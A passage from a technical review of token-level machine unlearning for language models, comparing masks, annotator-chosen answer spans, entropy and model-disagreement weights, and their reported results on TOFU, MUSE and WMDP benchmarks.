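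This balance lasts only while the model is about equally confident in the template on both sets. Suppose the model learns to distinguish forget questions from retain questions, and its confidence in the template falls to 0.5 on the forget answers but stays at 0.98 on the retain answers. The downward push then sums to 200 and the upward push to 8. The upward push grows only when the damage spreads to the retain answers. A retain set without the template offers even less protection, because no loss term directly restores those tokens.

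Sondej and Yang saw what may be this kind of conflict on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They ran Circuit Breakers, a method that pushes a model's activations on forget texts away from their original values. Partway through, training on the retain loss abruptly undid the earlier unlearning. They think the method had changed representations that the model also used for the retain texts, and that training then restored them.

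Using a retain set that closely matches the template of the forget text does not appear to solve the problem. In the RepSelect comparison, Sondej and colleagues gave the competing methods such a set for harmful answers about animals. It contained benign counterparts with nearly the same wording, such as a question about bathing an animal instead of drowning it. Fine-tuning on other harmful answers still fully restored the behaviour. Sondej and colleagues report that an ordinary set of safe answers worked about as well, but they give no figures.

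### The signal-to-noise argument

Wu and Zhou divide gradients into signal and noise using a low-dimensional "unlearning subspace", a set of directions in parameter space that remove the target knowledge. The part of the update inside this subspace is signal, and the part perpendicular to it is noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the ratio of their squared lengths.

The main premise is that the expected gradients of fact tokens lie entirely within the subspace, while those of all other tokens are at right angles to it. Dropping the other tokens then costs no signal. A further premise limits the correlation between the noise of any two tokens to ρ, which gives the bound

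expected noise ≤ (1 + ρ(T − 1)) × sum of the tokens' weighted squared noise

for a text of T tokens.

The capitals experiment is hard to reconcile with the main premise. If the subspace contains the whole gradient for Paris, it also contains most of the gradient for Madrid. Moving within it would damage the model's knowledge of Spain, yet all of that movement would count as signal in the ratio. If the subspace instead contains only what is specific to France, removing just the overlap with Madrid would leave 54% of the length of the Paris gradient (√(1 − 0.84²)). The fact token would then be a large source of noise that token selection would not remove.

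Overlap also causes the opposite problem. A word such as "Bahraini" may help the model retrieve other facts about the author, so dropping it could lose some signal.

Wu and Zhou describe ρ as "often small" because distant tokens correlate little, but they do not measure it. Their bound covers a single text, whereas the noise from a repeated token may be almost perfectly correlated across texts. They argue that the factor containing ρ matters little because it applies with and without token selection, and only the relative improvement counts. However, their proof of that improvement divides one upper bound by another. The true noise of the full update could be far below its bound, for instance if some gradients cancel, so the ratio does not guarantee any improvement.

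Their method could still help a lot with repeated structural tokens. In the scaled-up Aysha example, dropping those tokens would remove 71% of the update's squared length and none of the fact tokens' contribution. The argument is weaker for the common directions within the fact gradients, because token selection can remove those only by dropping the facts too.

### Removing shared directions from the update

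Several experiments modify the summed update, which gives a better idea of how much damage the shared part does. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced disruption masking, which applies the unlearning gradient to a weight only if its sign matches that of a running average of retain gradients. To a first approximation, every remaining change improves both objectives.

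The mask was tested on three models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, which unlearned either Python code or biology texts. Each model was then fine-tuned to see how much of the lost ability returned. MUDMAN combines the mask with gradient normalisation and simulated relearning attacks. It beat an adapted version of TAR, an earlier method that also simulates such attacks, by 40%, and the mask accounted for most of the gain.

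The signs agree for about half the weights, as they would for two unrelated gradients. Any conflict must therefore be concentrated in particular weights or be too small to show up in a count. One plot in the progress report also exaggerates the mask's benefit, since retain loss rises steeply without it. A commenter objected that better settings should keep retain loss nearly flat. The author replied that smaller unlearning steps would help but would make training much longer.

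Masking individual weights misses some of the shared part of the update. Because a token's gradient is an outer product, a direction common to many tokens affects whole rows and columns of a weight matrix. In an illustration based on one fact, the Paris fact, Sondej and Yang compared masking individual weights with masking whole rows and columns, using the Italian capital to decide what to mask. With individual weights masked, the damage to the Madrid fact was 33% as large as the forgetting of a paraphrase of the Paris fact. With whole rows and columns masked, it was 5%.

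The full method, CIR, subtracts the most common directions from both vectors before multiplying them: the mean and the leading components, 24 for the activations and 36 for the backpropagated signals. In one search on Llama-3.1-8B, this step was added to Circuit Breakers without any retain training, and each run stopped at the same small amount of damage. In runs that changed layers 6 to 12, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after a fine-tuning attack was 43.7% with the step and 57.2% without it. In the other layer ranges, the difference was 4 to 6 points.

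RepSelect is the most relevant comparison because its loss is ordinary gradient ascent. It sums the gradients over the forget set and shrinks the leading directions of this sum, with larger directions shrunk more. Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had moved a fixed distance from the original model's. Without the shrinking step, gradient ascent unlearned almost nothing within this limit. With the full method, the average per-token probability of the correct answers to WMDP's biology questions fell from 16% to 2% on Llama-3.1-8B, and rose to only 3.8% after a fine-tuning attack. The full method also includes a temporary adapter that brings out the unwanted knowledge first, but removing it made little difference on WMDP.

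This suggests that the shared directions cause most of the damage that gradient ascent does to general text, at least in its early steps. The explanation that these directions are not specific to the forget set is less convincing, because the leading ones matter even more for forget texts than for retain texts. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the ten leading directions accounted for 19.3% of the activation variance on forget texts and 4.5% on retain texts, a ratio of 4.3. For directions 300 to 400, the ratio was 1.4.

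Another ablation suggests that the shared part of the gradient comes mostly from the activations. Sondej and colleagues took the common directions from the retain set and found that removing them only from the backpropagated signals barely improved performance, while removing them from the activations helped much more. The activations describe the context in which the model makes a prediction, so when a fact token follows a common template, its own gradient contains the shared part.

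None of this shows how much of the damage comes from the gradients of function words themselves. The nearest evidence is from Sondej and Yang, who had GPT-4.1 write the forget texts as short sentences that stated little beyond the hazardous fact. They report that leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced the disruption, but they give no measurements.

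## Masking the prompt and everything but the answer

Rewriting a forget text to state little beyond the fact keeps other words out of the update. Masking serves the same purpose, but it leaves the text unchanged and drops the unwanted words' terms from the loss.

### The two masks

Write the question and the answer as one sequence of tokens, s₁ to sₙ, and give each position a mask value mᵢ of 0 or 1. The forget loss is then

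L_forget = Σᵢ mᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of tokens with mᵢ = 1, which are called targets. A prompt mask sets mᵢ to 0 on the question and 1 on the whole answer. An answer-span mask sets it to 1 only on the words of the answer that state the fact. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the question about Aysha Al-Hashim's genre has 14 tokens and its answer has 13.

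| Mask | Targets in the example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | The question and the answer | 27 |
| Prompt mask | Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired. | 13 |
| Answer-span mask | Love, Inspired | 2 |

A book or a news article has no prompt, so every token is a target. (Strictly, the first token is one only if a start-of-text marker precedes it, since the model otherwise has nothing to predict it from.)

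In the earlier example, which used invented confidences for a 19-token answer, the logit coefficients 1 − p added up to 0.69. The answer-span mask removes 0.46 of this, including 0.30 from "predominantly". "Love" supplies 0.20 of the remaining 0.23, so the first masked update mostly concerns that token.

If the code averages the loss over the targets, cutting 19 targets to 2 also multiplies the weight of each remaining token by 9.5. AdamW would undo most of that increase if the forget loss is the only loss. With a retain loss, the effect is similar to raising λ, the weight on forgetting. Comparing masked and unmasked training at the same λ can therefore change both which tokens are trained on and how heavily forgetting is weighted.

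### Which tokens the standard code trains on

Fine-tuning code often includes the prompt in the loss unless someone masks it. According to an answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *How do LLMs identify generation start point during fine-tuning?*, the labels copy the input by default, including the user's question and the chat-format markers. To mask the prompt, the code replaces the prompt tokens' labels with −100, which PyTorch's cross-entropy loss skips.

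TOFU uses a prompt mask. When Maini and colleagues fine-tuned models on the invented authors, they computed the loss over only the answer's tokens, and gradient ascent reverses the sign of that loss. This description does not specify whether the answer includes the end-of-text token, but the labels in the training code show whether it does in a given run. If the label after the final full stop is the end-of-text token instead of −100, gradient ascent also trains the model not to stop. An answer-span mask avoids this by excluding the end-of-text token, which is never part of the fact.

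*OpenUnlearning* (2025) combines benchmarks, unlearning methods and metrics in one code pipeline, and lists data processing among the areas where earlier work was fragmented. Two papers that report gradient ascent on TOFU may therefore have trained on slightly different tokens.

For raw text, *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) includes the code for its unlearning loss. The code takes the labels from the passage, shifted by one position, and excludes none of them. The variable called "mask" marks the actual next token within the vocabulary and doesn't select positions in the text.

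### What a mask leaves in place

A masked token is still part of the context. To predict "Love", the model uses attention to combine information from the question and the ten answer words before it. Backpropagation follows the same paths in reverse, so the gradient for "Love" changes how the model processes "Aysha" and "genre", even though neither word is a target. The shared wording could shape the updates in the same way in the experiment with Paris and Madrid, where the loss covered only the answer.

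The mask removes only the gradient from predicting the masked token. In the last layer, everything computed at a position after the attention step is used only to predict the next token, so it receives no gradient when that token is masked. Earlier layers at that position still receive gradient through later positions.

Masking a token after the last target removes it from the update completely. The model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the full stop after "Inspired" cannot affect the prediction of either fact token. The word "genre" can, so it still affects the update when masked.

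The probabilities of masked tokens can still change, because all predictions share the same parameters. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, observed this with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method related to gradient ascent whose updates shrink as a text becomes less likely than it was under the original model. When they applied NPO only to the fact words of the forget answers in TOFU's 5% split, the loss on the other words in those answers also rose. Llama-2-7B's model utility fell from 0.76 to 0.21, and to 0.11 when NPO targeted every answer token.

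### Asking another model for the answer words

Zhou and colleagues divide each forget answer into "unwanted words", which state the fact, and "general words". They tried two ways of doing this.

The first uses ChatGPT-4o, with instructions to pick the words that directly and sufficiently answer the question, such as places, occupations and technical terms. It should include the author's name only if the question asks for it, and leave out context such as "father" when the question is about the father's job. In the running example, this should leave "Love Inspired". Across three runs on the 1% split, the overlap between two runs' word lists was between 0.87 and 0.91, measured as the words both runs chose divided by all the words either run chose.

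The second uses DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks. The procedure hides one word of the answer at a time, and DistilBERT predicts it from the question and the remaining words. The procedure labels a word general if the prediction is correct and unwanted otherwise. It would probably label "of" correctly, but it could easily label "predominantly" unwanted, since "mostly" fits the blank just as well. Because the label depends on how hard a word is to predict, wording tokens tend to be labeled unwanted too.

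Zhou and colleagues also replace gradient ascent with a loss on the logits:

L = −(2/β) log σ(βd) − λ log p(general words)

Here σ is the logistic function, β and λ are settings, and d is the average fall in the unwanted tokens' logits since the start of unlearning. Differentiating the first term gives a push of 2σ(−βd)/K on the logit of each of the K unwanted tokens. At the start d is 0, so each gets a push of 1/K, however confident the model is. In the example, "Love" and "Inspired" would each get 0.5, whereas gradient ascent would give them 0.20 and 0.03. The push weakens as the logits fall. With β = 0.32, the value chosen for Llama-2-7B on the 5% split, an average fall of 10 reduces the push to about 8% of its initial size.

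One weakness is that a model can satisfy this term by lowering all its logits equally, which doesn't change any probability. The loss doesn't rule this out, but the forget-quality scores suggest the models did change their predictions.

The second term, the preservation loss, trains the model in the ordinary way on the general words in the forget answers. Unlike a retain loss, it is computed on the forget answers, so it can begin to correct damage before that damage affects the retain answers.

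The table shows Zhou and colleagues' results on the 5% split, where ChatGPT chose the fact words. The original models had a utility of 0.76 (Llama-2-7B) and 0.63 (Llama-3.2-3B). Forget quality is TOFU's p-value, and a value above 0.05 is a pass.

| Method | Forget quality, 7B | Utility, 7B | Forget quality, 3B | Utility, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, whole answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
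| Gradient ascent, fact words | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| NPO, whole answer | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| NPO, fact words | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Zhou and colleagues' loss | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss, whole answer | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss, fact words | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Zhou and colleagues' loss + retain loss | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

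Masking protected the 7B model's utility under gradient ascent but did almost nothing for the 3B model, and gradient ascent failed the forgetting test in every case. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the new logit loss, but it's hard to be sure because no run in the comparison applied that loss to whole answers. Zhou and colleagues also tuned β for their own method but left NPO's at its default.

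Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, reran both methods on the same split and found a much smaller difference. With Llama-2-7B, NPO and Zhou and colleagues' method had the same forget quality (0.63) and nearly the same utility (0.592 and 0.586). With Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou and colleagues' method had higher forget quality (0.72, compared with 0.63 for NPO), and NPO again had slightly higher utility.

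On MUSE's news articles, Zhou and colleagues used DistilBERT to choose the words and added a retain loss. Llama-2-7B's score for reciting the articles fell from 56 to 29, but its score on questions about their content fell only from 64 to 55. A model that had never seen the articles scored 20 on recitation and 32 on the questions. So the unlearned model recited much less of the text but could still answer most of the questions it could before. DistilBERT's poor choice of words may be partly responsible, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

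### Tagging nouns and names

Running a parser over the forget text is a way to choose targets that takes less compute. Dong and colleagues use spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, to find nouns and named entities, and apply their loss only to those tokens. They call this variant Focused UNDIAL.

UNDIAL itself isn't gradient ascent. It takes the original model's logits, subtracts a constant γ from the actual token's logit, and converts the result into probabilities. The model then trains towards these fixed probabilities. If the original confidence is p, the new target for the actual token is

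p′ = p e^(−γ) / (p e^(−γ) + 1 − p)

For a token with a confidence of 0.99 and γ = 10, one of the tested values, p′ is below 0.005. Without a mask, the training target therefore removes "the" almost as completely as "Love". The first push on the actual token's logit is p − p′, so it is largest for the tokens the model predicts most confidently, whereas gradient ascent pushes hardest on those it predicts least confidently. With the example's invented confidences, structural tokens account for about 86% of the summed pushes, compared with 23% under gradient ascent.

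So a mask should help UNDIAL more than it helps gradient ascent. Dong and colleagues tested the focused variant on 200-token passages that GPT-Neo models had memorised. At similar levels of extraction, it kept the quality of generated text higher than basic UNDIAL did, though they show this only as curves, without numbers. Basic UNDIAL with γ = 3 cut the extraction score of GPT-Neo-125M from 0.202 to 0.111. The model's MAUVE score, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.718 to 0.674.

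Koh and colleagues object that this kind of tagging ignores the question and treats all nouns or entities as equally informative. In the running example, the question already contains the nouns "author" and "genre" and the named entity "Aysha Al-Hashim". Dong and colleagues acknowledge that using nouns and entities is a simplification and may miss the sensitive information. They suggest detecting private data automatically as a possible improvement.

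### Marking private details in raw text

A passage without a question needs another definition of the fact to forget. SeUL, the method that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Forgetting*, propose, looks for private details. ChatGPT first lists the sensitive spans in a passage, guided by a few examples. It then rates each span from 0 to 2 without seeing the rest of the passage, and the procedure discards spans rated 0. The loss is plain gradient ascent on the remaining spans:

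L = Σ over spans Σ over tokens t in the span log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Wang, Zeng and colleagues compared these labels with those of two human annotators on 50 passages. The ChatGPT procedure found 75.1% of the human-marked spans, whereas a named-entity tagger found only 5.3%. In one passage that contained an e-mail address and a software licence, the ChatGPT labels covered the address, while the tagger mainly marked potential entities, whether or not they were sensitive. These results suggest that entity masks are poorly suited to private data, though the sample is small.

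ChatGPT also marked much more text than the humans did, 9.5% of an average passage compared with 3.1%. Even if it had found everything the humans marked, about two thirds of its targets would have been other text.

The team tested these labels on GPT-Neo-125M with 32 passages to forget. Gradient ascent on the full passages raised the model's average perplexity on dialogue, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 43.6 to 539.1. Using only the spans ChatGPT labelled raised it to 102.4. The model unlearned on those spans correctly predicted 14.6% of the sensitive tokens, compared with 22.9% after full gradient ascent and 62.4% before unlearning. The sensitive-token test favours SeUL because it used the same ChatGPT labels that defined SeUL's targets.

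Another version of SeUL doesn't use ChatGPT labels and instead selects tokens to which the original model gives a low probability. On GPT-Neo-125M it reached a perplexity of 179.8, which is worse than with the ChatGPT labels. The experiments on larger models used only this version, and its benefit over full gradient ascent was much smaller there. For GPT-Neo-1.3B, perplexity rose from 26.0 to 28.3 with selected tokens and to 32.4 with full passages.

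The same version protected the 1.3B model against a simple attack in which someone adds common knowledge to a deletion request. The team added a sentence such as "Trump is the 45th president of the United States" to every forget text. After full gradient ascent, the model continued "Trump is the 45th" with "Nation to Target Black Voters Ahead of Election Day". After selective unlearning, it still wrote "president of the United States". This single example is consistent with the arithmetic for tokens that recur in every forget text.

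### Where the answer span is hard to draw

An answer often repeats a name from the question. Koh and colleagues classify such repetitions as structural, and Zhou and colleagues' instructions exclude the author's name unless the question asks for it. This can fail for a word like "Bahraini", which could be the answer to another question about Aysha. An answer-span mask makes the word a target only in that other pair, which would train the model not to write it beside her name. In the genre answer, however, the preservation loss would train the model to write it there. Labelling each pair separately can't detect this conflict.

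Some answers spread the fact over a whole clause. In the TOFU answer about an author's advice on leadership, no single word conveys the advice, and selecting the whole clause also selects many wording and structural tokens. SeUL requires each selected span to be continuous. Zhou and colleagues' method can select scattered words, but they still expect it to struggle with benchmarks such as WMDP, where the knowledge may be spread across the text.

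Word order also determines which tokens are informative. If an answer says that Carmen Montenegro's "father was an Optometrist", the last word states the fact. If it said "the optometrist in the family was her father", his profession would become clear only at "father". Zhou and colleagues' rule of leaving out "father" in questions about occupations works for the first wording but not the second.

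The fact in a yes/no answer may be a single common word. Suppose the question is whether an author has won a prize, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "No" 0.09. Gradient ascent on "Yes" raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their probabilities, so "No" gets 90% of the total increase. The unlearned model would then tend to deny the prize, and anyone who knew it had been trained to forget this author could work out the true answer. Noun and entity masks would normally miss "Yes". DistilBERT might also label it as general, because it can guess the word from the rest of the answer, for example "she won the prize in 1998".

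When a word or name is made of several tokens, such as "Optometrist", the first token may determine the rest. Zhai and colleagues therefore apply their unlearning loss only to the first N tokens of each sensitive span, and keep the model's predictions for the general words close to the original. Unlike gradient ascent, their loss pulls the 5,000 highest logits of the original model towards a common value, so that no candidate stands out.

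They found that training with N = 3 produced as much forgetting as training on whole spans, while N = 1 hurt utility. With N = 3, Llama-2-7B had a forget quality of 0.71 on TOFU's 5% split and a utility of 0.624, close to the original 0.628. Forget quality was 0.14 using the first quarter of each span, 0.69 using the first half and 0.63 using the whole span. All these forget-quality values pass TOFU's test, so they are weak evidence for ranking the settings. Still, later tokens seem to add little once the model no longer begins the answer correctly.

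The later tokens may matter if a user supplies the beginning of the answer. If unlearning suppressed only "Love", a user who wrote the answer up to and including "Love" would still get "Inspired". Extraction strength would be only slightly higher if "Love" alone were suppressed (1 − 11/13, or about 0.15) than if both words were (1 − 12/13, or about 0.08).

### Annotation cost, privacy and mistakes

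Annotation is fairly quick on these benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues labeled TOFU with ChatGPT in several minutes and MUSE with DistilBERT in a few hours on a server with H100 GPUs. They didn't use ChatGPT for the books because one forget sample has about 175,000 words, more than the model could read at once. Splitting the books into chapters would avoid that limit but might lose context that identifies the sensitive words.

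Privacy is a more serious objection, because sending a private passage to an outside company for labelling conflicts with the purpose of a deletion request. DistilBERT and spaCy can avoid this by running locally, but their labels may be worse. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on the 5% split, the methods consistently reached higher forget quality with ChatGPT's labels than with DistilBERT's, and most also preserved more utility. A larger model running locally would probably narrow the gap.

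A local annotator can still miss facts, and the consequences depend on the loss. SeUL doesn't directly train the model to forget a missed span, so the model may still remember it. In Zhou and colleagues' method, a missed fact word counts as a general word, and the preservation loss trains the model to keep producing it. Missing a fact is therefore more harmful in their method than marking extra words, so the annotator should mark doubtful words as unwanted, even if that reduces utility somewhat.

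## Weights computed to find the tokens that carry the fact

All of these masks depend on an annotator, whether a person, a parser or another language model. Several methods compute the importance of each token from model predictions instead. They multiply the token's term in the forget loss by a weight wᵢ, which should be large on fact tokens and small on the rest:

L_forget = Σᵢ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

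A mask is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. Under gradient ascent, the push on a token's logit becomes wᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the weight multiplies a push that is already larger for uncertain tokens.

### Disagreement between two models

A model that has read the forget text should predict its facts much better than a model that hasn't, while both should predict "the" about equally well. Eldan and Russinovich compared two models' predictions for a similar purpose in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), an attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, turn the comparison into a selection rule called Selective Unlearning. They train one assistant model on all the data and another on the retain set only, and select token i if

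|p_full(yᵢ) − p_retain(yᵢ)| > γ

where γ is a threshold. If the two models gave "Love" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10, the difference of 0.85 would exceed a threshold of 0.8. With 0.99 and 0.98 for "of", the rule would leave that word out.

The loss also includes the two tokens before and the two tokens after each selected token, because preliminary experiments suggested that this helps remove the whole phrase. In the running example, selecting "Love" and "Inspired" would bring "genre", "of" and the full stop back into the loss, so three of the five targets would be structural.

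The rule detects whatever a model learns from the forget text, including its wording. A model trained on the sentence about Aysha Al-Hashim gives "predominantly" a high probability, while a model trained without it may give "mostly" a higher one, so the difference can be as large as for "Love". The rule can also miss facts that are easy to guess, because a model can predict them without the forget text. In the 1B models that Koh and colleagues measured, training on the forget authors raised the mean probability of the fact tokens by 0.54, which is below the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 that Wan and colleagues chose. If Wan and colleagues' assistant models behaved similarly, the rule would miss many fact tokens.

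They tried two kinds of assistant, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and an n-gram model. Fine-tuning a model like Mistral-7B on the retain set produces roughly the model that unlearning is supposed to imitate, so anyone who has the resources to do this could consider using that model directly. The n-gram model predicts each token from counts of short sequences and takes up about 20 MB.

The n-gram models for TOFU predict each token from only the two preceding tokens. Many different genres follow "genre of" in the training data, so these models give "Love" a low probability whether or not the data include Aysha. After "author Aysha", the full-data model gives "Al-Hashim" a probability near 1, while the retain-only model's training data don't contain the name. This assistant would therefore tend to select the repeated name and miss the first word of the genre, unless the window around "Inspired" recovered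 it.

The setting chosen for the Mistral assistants on TOFU looks wrong. The best pair was a model trained on all the data and one trained only on the forget set, and the rule selected tokens on which their scores differed by less than 0.9. Both models were trained on the forget text, so their scores should be close on both facts and function words. If the scores were probabilities, the rule selected nearly every token.

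Wan and colleagues combined selective gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. On TOFU's 10% split, word overlap with the forget answers fell from 0.39 to 0.01 with either n-gram or Mistral assistants, and to 0.00 with Gradient Difference on all tokens. The Truth Ratio score on the retain set was 0.44 with n-gram assistants, 0.48 with Mistral assistants and 0.39 with Gradient Difference. For questions about real authors, the order was reversed, with scores of 0.72, 0.67 and 0.75 respectively.

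Selection helped little on MUSE's news articles. The score for retained knowledge was 0.55 before unlearning, 0.17 after Gradient Difference, and 0.20 or 0.19 with selection. Accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, was 26% with n-gram assistants and 19% with Mistral assistants, while guessing would give 25%. One selectively unlearned model answered questions about the forgotten articles with strings such as "said said said noreferrer".

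### Entropy of the prediction

Entropy-guided token weighting, which Koh and colleagues propose, needs only the model that is being unlearned. At each position it computes the entropy of the prediction over the whole vocabulary:

Hᵢ = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

The entropy is 0 when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Their rationale is that a function word has few plausible alternatives, while a name such as "Carmen" could be almost any other name. With n tokens in the answer, the weight is

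wᵢ = n Hᵢ / Σⱼ Hⱼ

so the weights always average 1. The training code recomputes them at every step but treats them as constants when it calculates the gradient.

Entropy can distinguish positions where the model has the same confidence p, which no function of p alone can do. If p is 0.70 and a single other token has the remaining 0.30, the entropy is 0.61 (using natural logarithms). If the remaining 0.30 is instead spread evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the entropy is 4.14.

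The next table shows each kind of token's share of the summed coefficients wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when these weights are applied to the 19-token version of the running example. The confidences are the same invented ones as before.

| Kind of token | Plain gradient ascent | Entropy weights, one rival per token | Entropy weights, ten equal rivals for "Love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 23% | 3% | 2% |
| Wording | 43% | 62% | 47% |
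| Fact | 33% | 35% | 51% |

Entropy weights nearly eliminate the structural tokens, but if every remaining token has one plausible alternative, most of the structural tokens' share goes to "predominantly". The fact tokens gain substantially only if they have more alternatives than "predominantly" does. That is plausible for genres and birthplaces but false for a yes/no answer, which has at most one serious alternative.

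Facts that the model has memorised very well are also hard to identify by entropy. At a confidence of 0.99, the entropy is at most 0.17 even if the alternatives are spread over the whole vocabulary, which is close to the entropy of a function word. Koh and colleagues can partly adjust for this by dividing the logits by a temperature T before computing the entropy. They used T = 1.5 for the 1B and 3B models on the 10% split, which flattens the predictions.

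Another remedy is to measure the entropy after hiding whatever identifies the person. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) do this for models that answer questions about photographs in *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*. They replace the target's photograph with pictures of unrelated people, average the original model's predictions, and define a key token as one for which the averaged prediction has high entropy. In their example, the first two pieces of "Copenhagen" are key tokens, while "hagen" is predictable from the pieces before it. Strong memorisation of the fact no longer lowers the score much, because the model doesn't get the face that would trigger recall. Tokens that reflect a choice of wording should still score highly, since the choice between "mostly" and "predominantly" is just as hard to predict when the photograph shows a stranger.

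Entropy weights also don't automatically shrink as a token is forgotten. If unlearning reduced "Love" to a probability of 0.01 and spread the rest evenly over 50 other genres, the entropy of the prediction would rise from 0.50 to 3.9. The token's weight would then grow even though the model had already stopped producing it. Some other methods avoid this with a saturation weight, which shrinks as the model's confidence in a token falls. Koh and colleagues found that the distribution of weights kept roughly the same shape through ten epochs of training and ended close to that of a model retrained without the forget set, so this feedback seems to have been harmless at their settings.

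On TOFU's 10% split, Llama-3.2-1B with entropy weights passed the forget-quality test with a p-value of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for NPO and 0.002 for gradient ascent. Utility fell by 3.5% with entropy weights, 6.6% with NPO and 4.3% with gradient ascent. The 3B model with entropy weights also passed (0.47), but Llama-2-7B failed (0.01). NPO passed on Llama-2-7B (0.47) but lost more utility than entropy weights did (6.3% against 1.8%).

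Koh and colleagues chose each method's settings by the product of the two measures they report. They tuned the temperature for entropy weights but took most of the other methods' comparable settings from earlier work. Both choices make the comparison somewhat less independent. On WMDP with StableLM Zephyr 3B, they matched the methods at an MMLU accuracy of about 35%. Entropy weights lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 53.0% to 36.5%, and gradient ascent lowered it to 39.8%. A mask that selected named entities also lowered it to 36.5%, and it did slightly better on the cybersecurity questions.

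### Fact-token probabilities compared with a retrained model

An unlearned model should assign the fact about the same probability as a model that was not trained on the forget set would. Koh and colleagues checked this for Llama-3.2-1B by averaging the probabilities of the hand-labelled fact tokens. The table includes WGA, a form of gradient ascent that weights each token by a power of the model's confidence in it.

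| Model | 10% split | 5% split | 1% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.415 | 0.384 | 0.399 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.578 | 0.309 | 0.339 |
| WGA | 0.422 | 0.499 | 0.489 |
| Entropy weights | 0.415 | 0.365 | 0.418 |

Gradient ascent left the facts too likely on the 10% split and made them too unlikely on the smaller ones. Entropy weights came within 5% of the retrained model on every split. They matched it less closely with the 3B model, at 0.471 against 0.422 on the 10% split, but still had the smallest average gap of any method tested on that model.

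A matching mean is weak evidence that the individual probabilities match. A mean of 0.415 could come from half the tokens being near 0 and the other half near 0.83. On the 10% split, WGA's mean was close to the retrained model's (0.422 against 0.415), but WGA still failed TOFU's forget-quality test with a p-value of about 0.005. The means also depend on how strongly each method unlearns, which Koh and colleagues tuned separately for every split.

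### Sensitivity to the question's nouns

Wu and Zhou call their method TokenUnlearn. It hides all the nouns in the question and measures how far each answer token's log-probability changes:

Δᵢ = |log p(yᵢ | question, earlier answer tokens) − log p(yᵢ | masked question, earlier answer tokens)|

A large change suggests that the prediction depends on knowledge about the subject of the question, and a small one suggests general language ability. They combine this with the entropy, because a fact that the model has learned only weakly may show up as uncertainty:

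φᵢ = α Δ̄ᵢ + (1 − α) H̄ᵢ

The bars mean each quantity is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α defaults to 0.7. Hard selection trains on the 20% of tokens with the highest φ. Soft weighting gives each token the weight exp(φᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ/τ), with τ = 0.5.

The score is likely to favor the wrong tokens when an answer repeats the question. Masking the nouns in the question about Aysha Al-Hashim's genre removes her name, so the model can't copy it into the answer, and the log-probability of "Aysha" drops sharply. But when the model predicts "Love", the earlier answer tokens already include her name and the word "genre", so masking the question changes little. Hard selection keeps about four tokens of a 19-token answer, and the pieces of the name could take up all of them. The method would be more likely to select "Love" if the answer began with "She".

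Hard selection improved gradient ascent on the 10% split for all three models Wu and Zhou tested. The table gives extraction strength, which should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

| Model | Set | All tokens | Hard selection | Soft weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | Forget | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| | Retain | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2-7B | Forget | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
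| | Retain | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Forget | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| | Retain | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Soft weighting did almost as well on Qwen-3-8B, although it distinguishes between tokens much less sharply. With τ = 0.5, a token with the highest possible score gets only e² (about 7.4) times the weight of a token with the lowest. This makes it doubtful that finding the right tokens explains the whole improvement.

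Weighting the tokens also changes the balance between forgetting and retention. The soft weights of an answer add up to 1, whereas in the unweighted loss each token has a weight of 1, so they add up to the number of tokens. Hard selection keeps only a fifth of the tokens. The weight on the retention term was 0.1 throughout. A weaker forget loss alone could protect the retain set, though it wouldn't obviously explain why extraction strength on the forget set fell too. Training on a random 20% of tokens would help separate the effect of a weaker loss from that of the choice of tokens, but the main comparison doesn't include such a run.

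The entropy part of the score seems to contribute little. When Wu and Zhou varied its share between 10% and 60%, extraction strength on the retain set stayed between 0.65 and 0.69. On WMDP, they masked noun phrases in the passages. Hard selection with gradient ascent left Llama-2-7B's biology accuracy almost unchanged (42.1%, compared with 42.2% for all tokens) and lowered its cybersecurity accuracy from 27.4% to 23.2%.

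Their numbers can't be ranked against those for entropy weights alone, because the baseline results conflict. Plain gradient ascent with Llama-2-7B on the 10% split comfortably passed the forget-quality test in Wu and Zhou's run but failed it in Koh and colleagues' experiments, with a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

### Retain conflict

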